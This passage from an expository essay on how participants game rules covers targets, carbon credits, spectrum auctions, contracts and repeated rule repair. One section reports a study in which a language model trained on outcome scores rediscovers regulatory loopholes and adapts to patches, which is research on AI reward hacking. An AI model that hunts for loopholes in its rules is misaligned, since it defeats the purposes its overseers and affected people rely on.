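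That approach protects people who benefit from an error by accident much more than it protects someone who finds a flaw and builds a scheme around it. It also requires a court to investigate what the participant knew, which supporters of "code is law" hoped to avoid.

Designers can avoid some of these disputes by publishing a term against exploiting errors, but anyone who believes in the rules as written has to enforce that term too. FERC had published its ban on defeating a well-functioning market years before Chen's trades, so it was one of the written rules he traded under. His defenders can still argue that the ban was too vague for him to know what it prohibited. That is a reason to write clearer rules, but not to ignore a rule's purpose when the written rules protect it.

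## Whether a gamed result can be told from a real one

When a hospital reports shorter waits or a pupil's marks go up, the designer wants to know whether anything has really improved. All five views require an answer at some point, including the one meant to avoid the question by giving participants a reason to be honest.

The line between gaming and real improvement can be unclear even to someone who watches the work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways of preparing pupils for a test. Supporters of testing want the first three: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The last is cheating. The middle three are reallocation, alignment and coaching, and whether they count as gaming depends on what the school wanted from the test.

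### Making study the quickest way to a good grade

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student divides a fixed amount of time between several actions. The teacher sees only the marks and combines them into a grade. The student can study, which raises both the test mark and the homework mark, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of each has these effects:

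| One hour of | Test mark | Homework mark | Grade, equal weights | Grade, test worth 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | +1.5 | +0.6 |

If the two marks have equal weight, studying adds the most to the grade because it raises both, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either. The student will study as long as the test is worth between a third and two-thirds of the grade, and will cheat if it is worth 80%.

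A student who studies for three hours gets 6 on each piece of work, and so does one who cheats for two hours and copies for two. Nobody could tell them apart by their marks, but the second student has spent an extra hour, so the teacher doesn't have to catch anyone.

If studying raises marks slowly enough, no weighting of the marks will get the student to study. Suppose an hour of study adds only 1 to each mark. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, which leaves 20 minutes to raise them further.

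Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison determines in general whether a rule can induce the effort the designer wants. It compares an hour of that effort with the shortest time in which some mixture of actions would raise every measure by at least as much. If the mixture takes less than an hour, no rule that rewards higher scores can induce the effort. Otherwise some rule can, and a weighted sum of the measures is enough. The answer does not depend on how much time the participant has or how quickly the returns to effort diminish, although the right weights do.

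Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner had only one measure, speed, and was best off ignoring it. A second imperfect measure can make the first usable if the desired work raises both. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors. An owner can pay people to fake either one, but improving the restaurant raises both.

Both the designer and the participants need to know how much each kind of effort adds to each measure. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their own effort. A student who doesn't realise that studying also helps with homework might cheat even under the right weights.

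### Which way the cause runs

Past records often cannot show whether a rewarded behaviour causes the quality it is meant to indicate. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. In the company's records, contributors are better engineers, but the records could look the same whether contributing improves people's skills or skilled people simply contribute more. Rewarding contributions will improve the applicants in the first case, but in the second, applicants who rush to contribute will raise their scores without becoming better engineers.

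Miller and colleagues define improvement as the change in average true quality when people respond to a rule. If the change is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they call the result gaming. A rule may lead half the applicants to learn and the other half to pad their records, which an average would not show, so they also define improvement for individuals.

Their main theorem shows that designing a rule to reward improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose a procedure could take any data, together with how hard it is for people to change each feature, and either find a rule that produces improvement or report that none exists. A researcher who knows that skill and contributions are directly linked, but not which causes which, could use it to find out. She would name skill as the goal and specify that people can change only their contributions.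 Contributions must affect skill if the procedure finds a rule, and skill must affect contributions if it finds none. Repeating this for each link would reveal the direction of every link in a network of causes. Observation alone cannot generally reveal these directions, so no procedure can reliably design good incentives from observation alone. The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause.

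Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se", because a designer can run experiments. For example, an employer could pay a random group of engineers to contribute and test everyone's skill a year later.

A designer doesn't need to reward only causes of quality. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, yet an exam encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to sorting measures into causes and non-causes at all. A measure can rise through real improvement or through gaming, and the designer may see only the measure.

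### Four explanations for one good figure

From 2001 the government published a star rating for each National Health Service trust in England, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, based on about 50 targets. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

The reported figures improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

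Bevan and Hood point out that when a trust reports meeting a target, there are four possible explanations, which ministers could not tell apart. The trust may be doing well at everything. It may have neglected work that nobody measures. It may have satisfied the wording of the target while defeating its purpose, as some hospitals did when they put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Or it may have missed the target and altered the figures, which is misreporting rather than gaming in the strict sense.

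### Pile-ups at a threshold

Misreporting and gaming can both leave a trace in the data when a reward depends on meeting a threshold. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The number of arrivals normally falls gradually around the eight-minute mark, but some ambulance trusts had a spike there, which strongly suggests that they had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" their times.

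A pile-up of results at a limit can also have an innocent cause. Waiting times in emergency departments peaked at the four-hour limit, though less sharply. Doctors who hurry to see a patient before the limit produce the same peak as clerks who change the record.

Gamed results are easier to tell from real ones if the threshold differs between cases. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays long-term care hospitals a reduced rate for patients who leave before a set number of days. NBER's *Long-Term Care Hospitals Discharge Patients Strategically* explains that the rule was meant to ensure that these hospitals admit only patients who need long-term care. For certain patients on ventilators, Medical Xpress (2015) reports, a hospital received $79,128 if they left on day 29 or later, but could receive as little as $31,376 if they left on day 28. Einav, Finkelstein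 and Mahoney put the jump at about $13,500 across these hospitals.

*Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) found in Medicare payment claims that hospitals discharged a disproportionate number of patients just after the threshold. The threshold varies by diagnosis, and Medicare has also changed it over time for the same diagnosis. The paper used both kinds of variation to separate the effect of the payment from any medical reason to send patients home after, say, four weeks. The pattern was stronger at for-profit hospitals and at those that leading chains had bought.

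Eliason and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2013, 68% of patients left on or after the threshold day. That figure alone is weak evidence of gaming, because patients in these hospitals are supposed to need long stays. The sudden rise in discharges at the threshold is better evidence. Einav and colleagues add that the extra patients who leave just after the threshold are relatively healthy, as one would expect if hospitals had kept some who were ready to go.

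The delay clearly cost Medicare money, but it is less clear whether it harmed patients. An earlier version of the study by Eliason and colleagues reported worse outcomes for patients, while Einav and colleagues did not detect any compelling effect on deaths. Both findings could be right, since patients can be harmed without dying.

Looking for pile-ups misses gaming that does not move individual cases across a threshold. Critics alleged that some ambulance trusts met their target by moving depots from the countryside to towns. This would bring more calls within eight minutes and leave rural patients waiting longer, without creating a spike in the records. A pile-up also seldom shows which cases were gamed, because some patients who leave on day 29 would have left that day anyway.

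### Behaviour before and after a rule change

Another way to detect gaming is to see what participants do when the reward starts or stops. The waste gas HFC-23 provided an unusually good opportunity to do this. Factories produce it when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22, and over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits by destroying it. *Unchecked* (2024), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, cites an estimate that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million.

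The factories could claim credits only in some periods and up to a limit. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, two plants lowered their ratio of waste to product during those periods and raised it afterwards. One plant stopped making HCFC-22 until it could earn credits again. Many others produced exactly the amount eligible for credits.

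Coincidence is unlikely to explain why plants switch back and forth with the payments. A rule that changes only once gives weaker evidence, because other things may change at the same time. English waiting times fell after 2001, but extra money might have shortened them without any targets. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore compares England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the target regime. For example, if the share of patients waiting more than a year fell by 6 percentage points in England and by 1 in Scotland, this method would attribute the 5-point difference to the targets.

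They applied it to waits of over six, nine and twelve months. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but in both the English regime reduced the share of patients with long waits relative to Scotland. Later research, which also compared hospitals within England, found that waits fell without apparent damage to less closely monitored care.

Bevan and Hood's evidence of gaming is compatible with this. They claimed that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, not that it was fake. The comparison with Scotland shows that the targets changed recorded waits, but not that every hospital recorded them honestly. In 2002 auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Misreporting on that scale probably explains a small part of the national fall in recorded waits, though the auditors could have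 missed some.

This method needs a period without the reward. If a factory earns credits from the day it opens, nobody can observe how much waste it would have produced without them. The comparison also fails if participants anticipate the change. A factory that expects regulators to base its future allowance on its current waste has a reason to produce more waste before it earns any credits.

### Comparison with a measure that earns nothing

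A designer can also compare the rewarded figure with one that nobody has a reason to manipulate. In 2002–03, 139 of the 158 English hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours. In a survey, only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The official figures were evidently too high, unless many patients misremembered. But the survey figure also rose by 8 points, so part of the improvement was probably real.

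To detect gaming, a result has to be compared with a measure that the gaming does not affect. At the Russian plants that earned credits under a parallel scheme, waste gas rose while output of the useful product did not, which revealed the gaming. The same check would have missed some plants in developing countries. Schneider found that the credit rules largely determined how much of their product, HCFC-22, these plants made. A plant could therefore make more HCFC-22 to generate more waste, and its ratio of waste to product would look normal.

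The method also fails to detect harm in areas that are not measured. One major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms kept for all patients later showed that 25 of them had lost their vision over two years as a result. Comparing official and patient-reported waits for first appointments would not have revealed this harm.

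Atmospheric measurements provide a check that a factory can manipulate only by changing its emissions. By 2018 China and India had reported or promised large cuts in HFC-23, which implied that the world was emitting about 2,400 tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites a study that inferred 15,900 tonnes from atmospheric measurements. But such measurements cannot easily identify who is responsible. Scientists attributed between 20% and 50% of the gap in 2015–22 to unreported emissions from China and could not fully explain the rest.

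A check may also stop working once its results have consequences. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Researchers later applied a statistical test to old death records and found that it would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known about such a test, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below its threshold, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion. They recommend unannounced visits as well as statistics, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that do not appear in the data.

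### When the regulator already knows

Detection does not always help, because a regulator may have reason to pay for a result it knows is false. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, shows how this can happen with carbon credits. Suppose someone can invest in a business that emits 10 units of greenhouse gas or in a chemical plant that emits 100. Equipment could cut the plant's emissions to 20. Without credits, neither the plant nor the equipment is worth the money.

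The regulator knows all this and announces that it will give such plants no credits. But once the investor has built the plant, emissions will be 100 if the regulator refuses credits and 20 if it grants them, so it grants them. The investor foresees this and builds the plant, and emissions end up at 20 instead of 10. Calel argues that repeating the game is unlikely to help, because the investor does best by always building. The regulator needs a way to commit to refusing. Failing that, Calel thinks it may be better to take such projects out of the credit market and pay directly for destroying the gas.

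Proof that plants gamed a scheme also does not show how much harm the scheme did overall. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, accept that the rules encouraged plants to produce extra waste. But other, deliberately cautious rules gave no credit for some real emissions cuts. The three estimate that these uncredited cuts nearly equalled the excess credits, so the projects had little effect on net emissions on average. Their data came from 12 projects in China and Mexico, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

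The same may not be true of Russia, where oversight was weaker. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that three of the four plants in the Russian study had lost their environmental safeguards and the fourth never had any.

### What the evidence means for the five views

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result supports the case for rules under which participants do best by being honest, because the teacher in their model never has to detect cheating. But she has to know beforehand what each kind of effort achieves, and Miller and colleagues show that ordinary records may not contain this information. Redesign looks promising where the fault is as visible as Medicare's jump in payment. In simulations by Eliason and colleagues, other payment schedules saved Medicare substantial sums without harming patients.

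Designers who correct for manipulation need to know how much of it there is, which is harder to establish than whether it occurs. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) presents a method that ranks participants by how readily they game, but can only partly determine the amount of gaming. The paper tests the method on "upcoding" in Medicare, the practice of recording more serious diagnoses to collect higher payments. The method assumes that differences between participants come only from gaming, and not from, for example, the quality of their care. An auditor could use the ranking to decide whom to visit first, but a fair correction requires knowing the amount, and few designers can run paid trials like those in Kenya.

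The English targets complicate the case for weak rewards. Threats to managers' jobs led to gaming, some of it harmful, but they also shortened waits more than Scotland's gentler approach did. Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make the details of assessment less predictable and have someone audit the data, which the government had largely failed to do.

Regulators who enforce a rule's purpose usually have to prove a case against a particular participant, and group statistics seldom do that. A cluster of discharges at day 29 is good evidence that hospitals delay them, but weak evidence that a hospital kept any one patient for the money. FERC had stronger evidence against Chen in his messages and in trades that cancelled out exactly. A chemical plant that shuts down whenever its credits stop is almost as clear a case. Enforcement by purpose therefore works best against conduct that makes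 no sense without the payment, and less well against ordinary decisions that the payment has slightly altered.

People who would hold everyone to the written rules can reply that this uncertainty is a reason not to punish anyone on suspicion. But the eye patients who lost their sight and the companies that lost refunds to Chen were harmed by rules they had not written. Supporters of written rules also need a way to detect false records, because an ambulance trust that records a nine-minute response as eight minutes has broken those rules.

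## Whether repeated repair closes the loopholes

A designer who catches participants gaming a rule will usually try to repair it. If each repair leaves fewer loopholes, a bad rule eventually becomes sound, and designers can start with a rough draft. But if participants find new loopholes as fast as designers close old ones, the repairs never end. Government auctions provide some of the best evidence that repair can work, because their rules and many of the bids are public.

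### Bids that nobody had to pay

In 1993 the Australian government sold licences for satellite television by sealed bid. Two little-known companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with bids of A$212 million and A$177 million, although The Independent reported that people had generally expected A$60 million to A$90 million. Neither company could raise the money in time. Each had paid only a A$500 fee, and the government had set no penalty for default.

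The economist Paul Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, cites an account in which two bidders each submitted many different bids for the same licences and, after long delays, defaulted on the bids they did not like. Klemperer describes such bidders as bidding for options on prizes instead of for the prizes themselves. Suppose a company bids 90, 120 and 200, and the best rival offers 80. The company wins with 200 but defaults, so its bid of 120 becomes the highest. It defaults again and gets the licence for 90. If the rival had offered 110, the company would have stopped at 120.

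The government responded by requiring later bidders to pay a 5% deposit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993). On Hi Vision's bid, the deposit would have been A$10.6 million, which would keep out a company with no money but not necessarily stop a rich one from submitting several bids. In the example, a company that defaulted on its bid of 120 would lose a deposit of 6 but save 30. A penalty equal to the difference between the two bids would remove that gain.

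Later Australian auctions had fuller rules. The Australian Government's *Radiocommunications (Spectrum Licence Allocation – 500MHz Band) Determination* (1996), which covered a sale of radio spectrum, has separate provisions for a withdrawal penalty, for default and for reallocating defaulted lots. The Australian Government's (2000) auction rules still provided for bidders to forfeit money they had put up, so the repair lasted at least in the written rules.

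Other countries later made the same mistake. Bajari and Yeo's *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2008) describes a 1995–96 sale of mobile-phone licences that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved for smaller firms. The largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.2 billion and then went bankrupt. The FCC reclaimed licences from NextWave and others and resold them at nearly three times the original price, but NextWave used bankruptcy law to keep its own, and most of the resales fell through. NextWave later sold licences in 23 markets to Verizon for $3 billion. A default penalty does little to deter a bidder that can escape it through bankruptcy, and Klemperer notes that such an auction favours poorly financed firms over those that cannot default. He says India's spectrum auctions had the same problem.

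### Messages in the last three digits

The FCC sells many regional licences at once. In each round, companies can raise the bid on any licence they are eligible for, and the auction ends after a round with no new bids. Zhang (2020) notes that this format, which the FCC introduced in 1994, has come to dominate spectrum sales around the world. In the early auctions, everyone could see who had made each bid, and bidders could type in any amount above the minimum.

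*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) shows how some companies used that freedom to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. In an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In one round US West raised its bid for Rochester and also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 for 35 rounds. US West used the last three digits to tell McLeod which market to leave. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 and bid for Rochester again. US West then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's Iowa licences and raised its own bid for Rochester, which it won. The threats cost US West nothing because McLeod outbid it in both Iowa markets.

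Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of this kind, 23 of them with market numbers in the bids. The threats worked about half the time. Six of the 153 bidders used them regularly and together won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

The government's loss is hard to estimate. On the licences that companies won after making threats, the estimated losses ranged from $3 million to $23 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But threats may also have kept prices down where no episode took place, since a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. After adjusting for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that on the licences open to large companies the six bidders paid about $3.06 per resident, while others paid $4.41. They stress that the evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claim about any bidder's intent.

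The coded bids appeared in the FCC's eleventh auction. From its sixteenth, bidders had to choose from a short menu of amounts, usually nine, instead of typing a figure, which made it impossible to write a market number into a bid. According to Bajari and Yeo, about half of all bids were above the minimum in an auction held before the change, compared with about 1% in the two they examined that used the nine-amount menu.

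However, 14 of the 37 episodes had involved no market number, and Cramton and Schwartz warned that such threats would probably continue. Bajari and Yeo describe a likely case from 2006. Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii. T-Mobile took the licence back in round 117, and in the same round it outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it made no other bids. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and made no further bids in Hawaii.

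In 2008 the FCC hid bidders' identities until the auction was over. It had considered doing so in 2006, but decided to keep them public if bidders were initially eligible to buy, in total, at least three times the spectrum on sale. The ratio came to 3.04, so identities stayed public. The phone company MetroPCS argued that hiding identities would hurt small firms, which need to know who else is bidding to reassure their lenders about what a licence is worth.

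Bajari and Yeo counted 38 apparent episodes of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008 by their strictest definition, although bidders made more than twice as many bids in 2008. Many of the 17 must be coincidences, since bidders could no longer see whom to punish, and some of the 38 may be too. We would expect a fall if the second repair worked, but Bajari and Yeo do not treat it as proof because the licences and bidders also differed between the two auctions.

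Bidders can communicate through prices alone, as a German spectrum auction showed in 1999. The auction offered ten blocks, and each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20, and T-Mobil, its only serious rival, understood the bids as an offer to take five blocks each at 20 million. The auction ended after two rounds with that result. A rule against codes would not have caught this, because the message was in the prices themselves.

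Klemperer concludes that a regulator who tried to outlaw all such behaviour would need cumbersome rules that still would not fully work. He would rather change the auction, for example by ending an ascending auction with a round of sealed bids, where nobody can retaliate against a rival's final bid.

### Why designers loosen tight rules

A repair also lasts only if the people who later administer the rule keep it. Before the 1993 fiasco, Australia's communications department had normally required a 5% deposit, but The Independent reported that it waived the requirement for the satellite sale. The government's repair therefore restored the department's usual safeguard.

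Jehiel and Newman give a general reason why designers drop such safeguards. When a rule deters gaming, people don't see evidence that gaming is possible. They see only the good results, so they may decide that the rule's burdens outweigh its benefits.

In their model, an employer has a project worth 0.8 if it succeeds. The chance of success equals the worker's effort on it, and effort costs the worker half its square. The employer can observe only whether the project succeeds, so she pays for success. If gaming is possible, the worker gains 0.5 from each unit of effort he puts into it, and the employer gains nothing.

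The cheap contract pays 0.4 for success. If gaming is impossible, the worker chooses an effort of 0.4 and the employer earns 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16. If gaming is possible, a unit of effort earns him 0.5 from gaming but only 0.4 from work, so he does no work and she earns 0. The tight contract pays 0.5 for success, just enough to keep him working, and she earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15 whether or not gaming is possible.

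Let q be the probability the employer assigns to gaming being impossible. The cheap contract earns her 0.16q on average, so she prefers it when q is above 0.15/0.16, or about 94%. She could instead forbid gaming with an enforced clause, but in this example that would earn her more than the higher wage only if enforcement cost less than 0.01.

Each new employer forms her belief by watching an existing firm, where she can see whether the worker games but not what his contract says. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that gaming is impossible. If she sees gaming, she writes a tight contract. If she sees none, her confidence rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 95%, and she writes the cheap contract. The 0.5 is the chance that she would have seen gaming if it were possible, since in that case half of all firms have the cheap contract in the model's steady state.

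If gaming is possible, an employer who writes a cheaper, looser contract will find that her worker games it. A newcomer who watches her firm will see this and write a tight contract. A newcomer who watches that second firm will see no gaming and write a loose contract again. The cycle continues even though everyone in the model reasons correctly from what they have seen.

Employers could be slightly worse off without loopholes. With the same starting belief of 90%, the model has another equilibrium in which everyone always writes the tight contract. Nobody sees gaming, so nobody learns whether it is possible, and every employer earns 0.15. In the equilibrium with loopholes, employers earn 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × (0.15/2), or about 0.152 on average, because those who get cheated provide information that the others use.

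Loopholes become rarer when new employers watch more firms. If gaming is possible and each new employer watches one firm, half of all contracts have the loophole. Under Jehiel and Newman's formula, the share falls to about 17% if each watches ten firms and 3% if each watches a hundred. Looking further back also helps. If employers start out more than 94% confident and watch only firms of their own time, nearly all of them may write cheap contracts in one period and tight ones in the next. These swings usually die out when employers draw on several past periods.

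Newcomers could also learn from the contracts themselves, since a restrictive contract suggests that someone once had a reason to write it. But contracts seldom explain their terms. In Jehiel and Newman's example, a ban on gathering in the coffee room might exist to prevent idle chat or to protect people from asbestos in the ceiling. If an employer recorded why she added each clause, her successors would be less likely to remove one by mistake.

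When there are several ways to game a contract, the model can produce a longer cycle. Employers add a clause against the first kind of gaming, then another against the second, until an employer who has seen neither goes back to the simplest contract.

Jehiel and Newman do not test the model on data, and they assume that employers do not learn from stories about other people's failures. That assumption is plausible for the pay schemes of ordinary firms, which outsiders rarely hear about. It fits large public auctions less well, since newspapers abroad covered Australia's failure and economists still teach it. The reports also give no reason for the department's decision to waive its deposit, so the case resembles the model but does not confirm it.

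### Better contracts with more to go wrong

In 2016 the clothing retailer J. Crew moved $250 million of trademarks out of the reach of lenders who had accepted them as collateral. In the 87,000-word loan agreement, its advisers had found a permission meant to help the company invest overseas without extra tax. J. Crew claimed that this permission, together with others, also allowed the transfer. Neiman Marcus, PetSmart and Cirque du Soleil later made similar moves.

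The lenders had expert lawyers, and such lawyers usually start from earlier contracts that worked. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, Ayotte and Badawi use a simulation to explain how serious loopholes can still arise. An agent moves around a board of 100 squares, some of which hold investments. A good investment earns 10 points and a bad one loses 40. The contract contains 128 instructions, one for each situation the agent can meet. Each instruction either specifies the agent's move or lets him choose, in which case he takes any investment he finds, good or bad.

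Ayotte and Badawi started with 200 random contracts. Each new contract combined parts of two older ones, with a few random changes, and the highest-scoring contracts were the most likely to be copied. They ran this process for 300 generations and repeated it 100 times.

| | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Squares the agent visits | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Average score after one key instruction fails | −9.2 | −22.6 |

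The early contracts could not distinguish good investments from bad ones, so they protected the score by keeping the agent in a small area. Later contracts were better at steering him past bad investments and could safely let him explore. But that freedom made errors more damaging. When Ayotte and Badawi changed one instruction that normally kept the agent away from bad investments, the score fell by 18.5 points in generation 50 and by 44.5 in generation 300. Later contracts also had more instructions whose failure would do serious damage.

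The contracts therefore improved on average while becoming more vulnerable to a single mistake. Ayotte and Badawi inserted these mistakes on purpose, so the simulation does not show that agents exploited more loopholes over time. They acknowledge that it also leaves out foresight. Real lawyers can often anticipate a problem and check a dangerous clause more carefully than a harmless one.

A contract can limit the damage from a loophole that nobody has found. Ayotte and Badawi note that J. Crew could move only $250 million because other terms capped how much it could invest. High-yield bonds often have no such caps, so the same loophole is more dangerous there.

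### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated repair on versions of real rules, with a language model as the participant. Their benchmark, SocioHack, includes 32 simulated environments built from regulations in fields such as finance and healthcare. In each case, people had found loopholes and the authorities had later closed them with amendments. The researchers removed the amendments and checked whether the model would find the same loopholes.

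The model receives the regulation, its own role and a list of the points each outcome adds or subtracts, with no instruction to look for loopholes. It writes several plans, and a second language model identifies the actions in each plan and scores the results under fixed rules. Training then makes the first model more likely to write plans like those that scored well. Whenever a loophole succeeds, the system adds a clause to close it, and later plans that break the clause receive no points.

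After ten rounds, the trained model had rediscovered an average of 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments closed. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. Four other models trained the same way rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

Liu and colleagues compared training the model against three methods that left it unchanged but let it write the same number of plans. They also built 20 environments with invented rules and planted loopholes, and rewrote each as a story set in a fictional world. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

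| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Writing all the plans at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Trying again after each new clause | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Much of the 61% does not depend on training, since the same model found 54% without it by writing many plans. The historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may already have read about some of them. Training gave a modest advantage on real regulations and none on planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented environment has one main weakness, so little is left to find once a method has discovered it. Real regulations have several weaknesses that interact.

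Larger penalties made little difference. The scoring lists deduct points for bad outcomes, such as the suspension of an account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from zero to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still rediscovered most of the historical ones at 20 times the original level. A likely reason is that a good loophole avoids the outcomes on the list, so raising the penalties for them doesn't lower its score.

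The researchers continued for 100 rounds in five environments: government procurement, airline tickets, a basketball league's salary cap, drug patents and credit cards. The system found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each, and the total kept growing throughout. Many of the new clauses addressed the visible features of the previous plan but not its underlying method. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans adapted much the same method to satisfy the new wording.

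The patches had some effect. The highest scores mostly came early, and later loopholes tended to earn less. In the last round, no plans passed in four environments, and 17% passed in the fifth. But a rulebook that rejects every plan may also reject honest ones, so a low pass rate doesn't show that the rules have become sound.

The drug-patent environment also suggests that automated patching can find sensible reforms. The first patch matched a change that Congress made in 2003, and the next ones resembled limits that followed from a Supreme Court decision in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues say the method tends to produce this order but does not guarantee it.

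The researchers describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. The simulator simplifies how institutions work, and a language model decides whether a strategy matches a real amendment, although its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 test cases. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, or repairs reviewed by people or checked by a formal method. The 100 rounds therefore show that one automated way of patching did not settle, but other ways still might.

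### What separates lasting repairs from temporary ones

The repairs that lasted removed either the means of gaming or the profit from it. The FCC's menu removed the means, because bidders who can't choose the digits of a bid can't write a market number into it. Another case from Klemperer shows how a repair could remove the profit. In 2000 Turkey sold two telephone licences one after the other, and set the minimum price of the second at the selling price of the first. One firm bid so much for the first licence that nobody would pay as much for the second, which went unsold, so the firm faced no new competitor.

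Suppose a government sells two licences in turn, and the winning bid for the first sets the minimum price for the second. A licence is worth 100 to a firm with a competitor and 250 to a firm without one. A firm that bids 200 for the first licence gains 50, because no rival will pay 200 for a licence worth 100. If the government instead fixes the second minimum at 80 before the sale, a rival will buy the second licence and the first firm will lose 100. The first firm then has no reason to bid so high, and the government does not have to define or prohibit an excessive bid.

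Many of SocioHack's clauses described and prohibited a plan that had worked, while the scoring list still rewarded the same results. The system could not change that list, but a human designer can often change what a rule rewards, as Lincoln Electric did when it stopped paying typists by the keystroke.

Even a well-targeted repair may leave participants with their original motive. After the FCC introduced its menu, bidders still wanted to divide the licences cheaply and could still see one another's names, so threats continued in another form. Hiding the names was a better repair because every threat of this kind depends on knowing whom to punish. When designers find two or three loopholes that serve the same purpose, they can look for a requirement that all of them share.

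The number of people who write the rules probably matters too. One agency ran the American spectrum auctions, kept records of every bid and could compare each sale with the last. Thousands of employers and lenders write their own contracts, and most see only a few contracts besides their own. Jehiel and Newman's cycle is more likely among these employers and lenders, and a shared record of past failures would help them more.

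Designers can also look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators use systems like theirs to test draft rules, with experts checking the results. Such testing would supply some of the foresight missing from Ayotte and Badawi's simulated contracts. The 61% figure is encouraging for that purpose, although the system missed about four in ten of the loopholes people had already found.

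SocioHack's penalties applied only to outcomes that the designers had listed in advance, whereas the rule FERC used against Chen needs no such list. The experiment did not include a penalty of that kind, so its penalty result is not strong evidence against enforcing a rule's purpose to deal with the loopholes that remain.

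## Whether more capable participants widen the gap

The language model in SocioHack rediscovered about three-fifths of the loopholes that real regulators had closed, and stronger models already exist. More capable participants find more loopholes, which could widen the gap between rules and their purposes, but they also see more quickly when honesty is their best strategy. In the earlier example with three students, a good adviser would tell student 2 to rank school B first under the Boston rule and to rank the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, while a poor adviser might get both wrong.

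The effect of capability may therefore depend on the mechanism. It also depends on whether a participant who could exploit a rule is inclined to. For an AI system, that inclination comes largely from its training and its user's instructions.

### AI agents in matching markets

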